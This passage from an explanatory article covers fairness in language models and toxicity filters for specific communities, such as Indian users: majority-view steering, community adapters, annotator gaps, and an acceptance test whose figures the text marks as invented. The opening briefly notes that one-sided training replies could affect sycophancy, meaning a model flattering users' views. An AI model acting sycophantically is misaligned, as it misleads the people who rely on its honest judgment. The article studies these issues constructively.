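These experiments have several limitations. The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each version only once. None of the groups was an ethnic minority. The training replies also argued for one side without hedging, which could itself affect sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues suggest training on groups formed at random, which would help separate the effect of a group's views from other properties of its data.

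Steering a model toward a group's most common answer also creates minorities within the group. If 40% of a group choose one answer, 35% another and 25% a third, the method treats the first as the group's view and steers the model away from what the other 60% think. Developers should let users choose or adjust a version of the model instead of guessing their group and assigning one.

### Separate models for a community

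Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each group. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior while leaving the original weights unchanged. A community could train an adapter on data it selects, decide who may use it and withdraw it if it causes harm. The community would also control the categories and the test, which it does not with a company's demographic setting.

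An adapter is less likely to be enough when the underlying model handles the community's language poorly. The community then needs much more text and computing power, and may need to build its own basic resources, as Masakhane has done for African languages. The resulting model could still perform worse than a large general one, so the community should compare the two on the same new test items before adopting its own.

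A separate model also doesn't fix the main product. If a company offers a filter for Indian English but leaves its default filter unchanged, most Indian users will probably keep using the default. Their posts will also pass through filters that other people chose. Separate models make the most sense when a community wants different behavior, and much less sense when a company hasn't made its product accurate for everyone.

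### Views that nobody in the data expressed

Suppose none of a dataset's annotators know the word "presstitute", so they all label it "not offensive". The dataset would be the same whether Indian journalists find the word deeply insulting or consider it a harmless joke. Any training method that uses only this dataset would therefore produce the same model in both cases, and that model must be wrong in one of them.

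This argument applies to every method described here. Separate outputs can reproduce only the judgments of annotators in the dataset, and a jury can't include an Indian journalist if none helped annotate the data. Training for the worst-served group leaves out any group whose preferences nobody recorded.

A language model may have learned the word from web text, so it can sometimes predict a view that is missing from the labels. But the team can't tell whether the prediction is right without asking someone from the group. Wang and colleagues trained a model without annotators from Brazil, Oceania and several other groups, and found that its earlier learning only partly made up for the missing ratings. It predicted individuals' ratings about as well for the missing groups as for the others, but its squared error on group averages was 0.310 for the missing groups and 0.255 for the groups it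 had trained on.

### An acceptance test

A team should decide what a model must achieve before training it, and test it on people and items that played no part in the training. These are invented results for a toxicity filter that is meant to serve Indian users as well as it serves others:

| Check | Indian users | Other users | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 7% | 6% | Gap of at most 2 points | Pass |
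| Correlation with the group's ratings, divided by its ceiling | 0.80 | 0.80 | Gap of at most 0.05 | Pass |
| Abusive posts caught, among items the group wrote | 55% | 85% | At least 80% for each group | Fail |
| Harmless posts removed when they name the group | 15% | 6% | Gap of at most 2 points | Fail |

The check on harmless posts measures accuracy on the group's own language. It requires ordinary posts by Indian users, including posts that mix English with other languages, and Indian annotators to decide which ones are harmless. The sample must also be large. With 1,000 harmless posts from each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.2 points, so the real gap could be 3 points when the measured gap is 1. With 5,000 from each group, the margin falls to about 1 point, which is just enough to support the pass. The team should measure missed abuse in the same way, because a filter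 that removes nothing would pass the check on harmless posts.

To measure agreement, the team divides the filter's correlation with each group's ratings by that group's reliability ceiling, which corrects for noise in the ratings. If the filter correlates at 0.60 with Indian users' ratings and at 0.76 with other users' ratings, and the ceilings are 0.75 and 0.95, the corrected agreement is 0.80 for both groups. The team should use new annotators for this test, because a model may have learned the habits of the people who labeled its training data.

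Test items written by members of the group can reveal problems the team didn't know to look for. For an abuse filter, members can write abusive posts paired with harmless ones that look similar, such as a post that calls reporters "presstitutes" and another that criticizes the insult. Other members should then label the posts, so that the test doesn't depend on each writer's opinion. For comparison, users outside the group should write items about insults they know. If the filter does badly on both sets, invented items may be harder than ordinary ones.

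To check for stereotyping, the team can compare the model's scores for harmless sentences that differ only in the group they name, such as "You are a Tamilian!" and "You are a Californian!". If the product predicts a group's reactions, the team should also compare the predictions with real ratings. A model that has learned a stereotype may exaggerate how much the group differs on average from other people, or predict that all its members will answer alike. Written instructions are not enough to prevent this. Wang and colleagues used a prompt that forbids inferring an opinion from someone's identity, yet one of their trained models still suggested that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offensive content.

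The filter has to pass every check, because a good score on ordinary posts doesn't help someone whose harmless post the filter removes for naming their ethnic group. The failures also need different remedies. If the filter misses insults that no annotator recognized, the team has to collect labels from people who know them, since the old labels don't contain that knowledge. If it removes harmless posts that name a group, the team can add such posts to the training data or change the cutoff, then repeat the whole test with new items to check that the filter hasn't started to miss real abuse.
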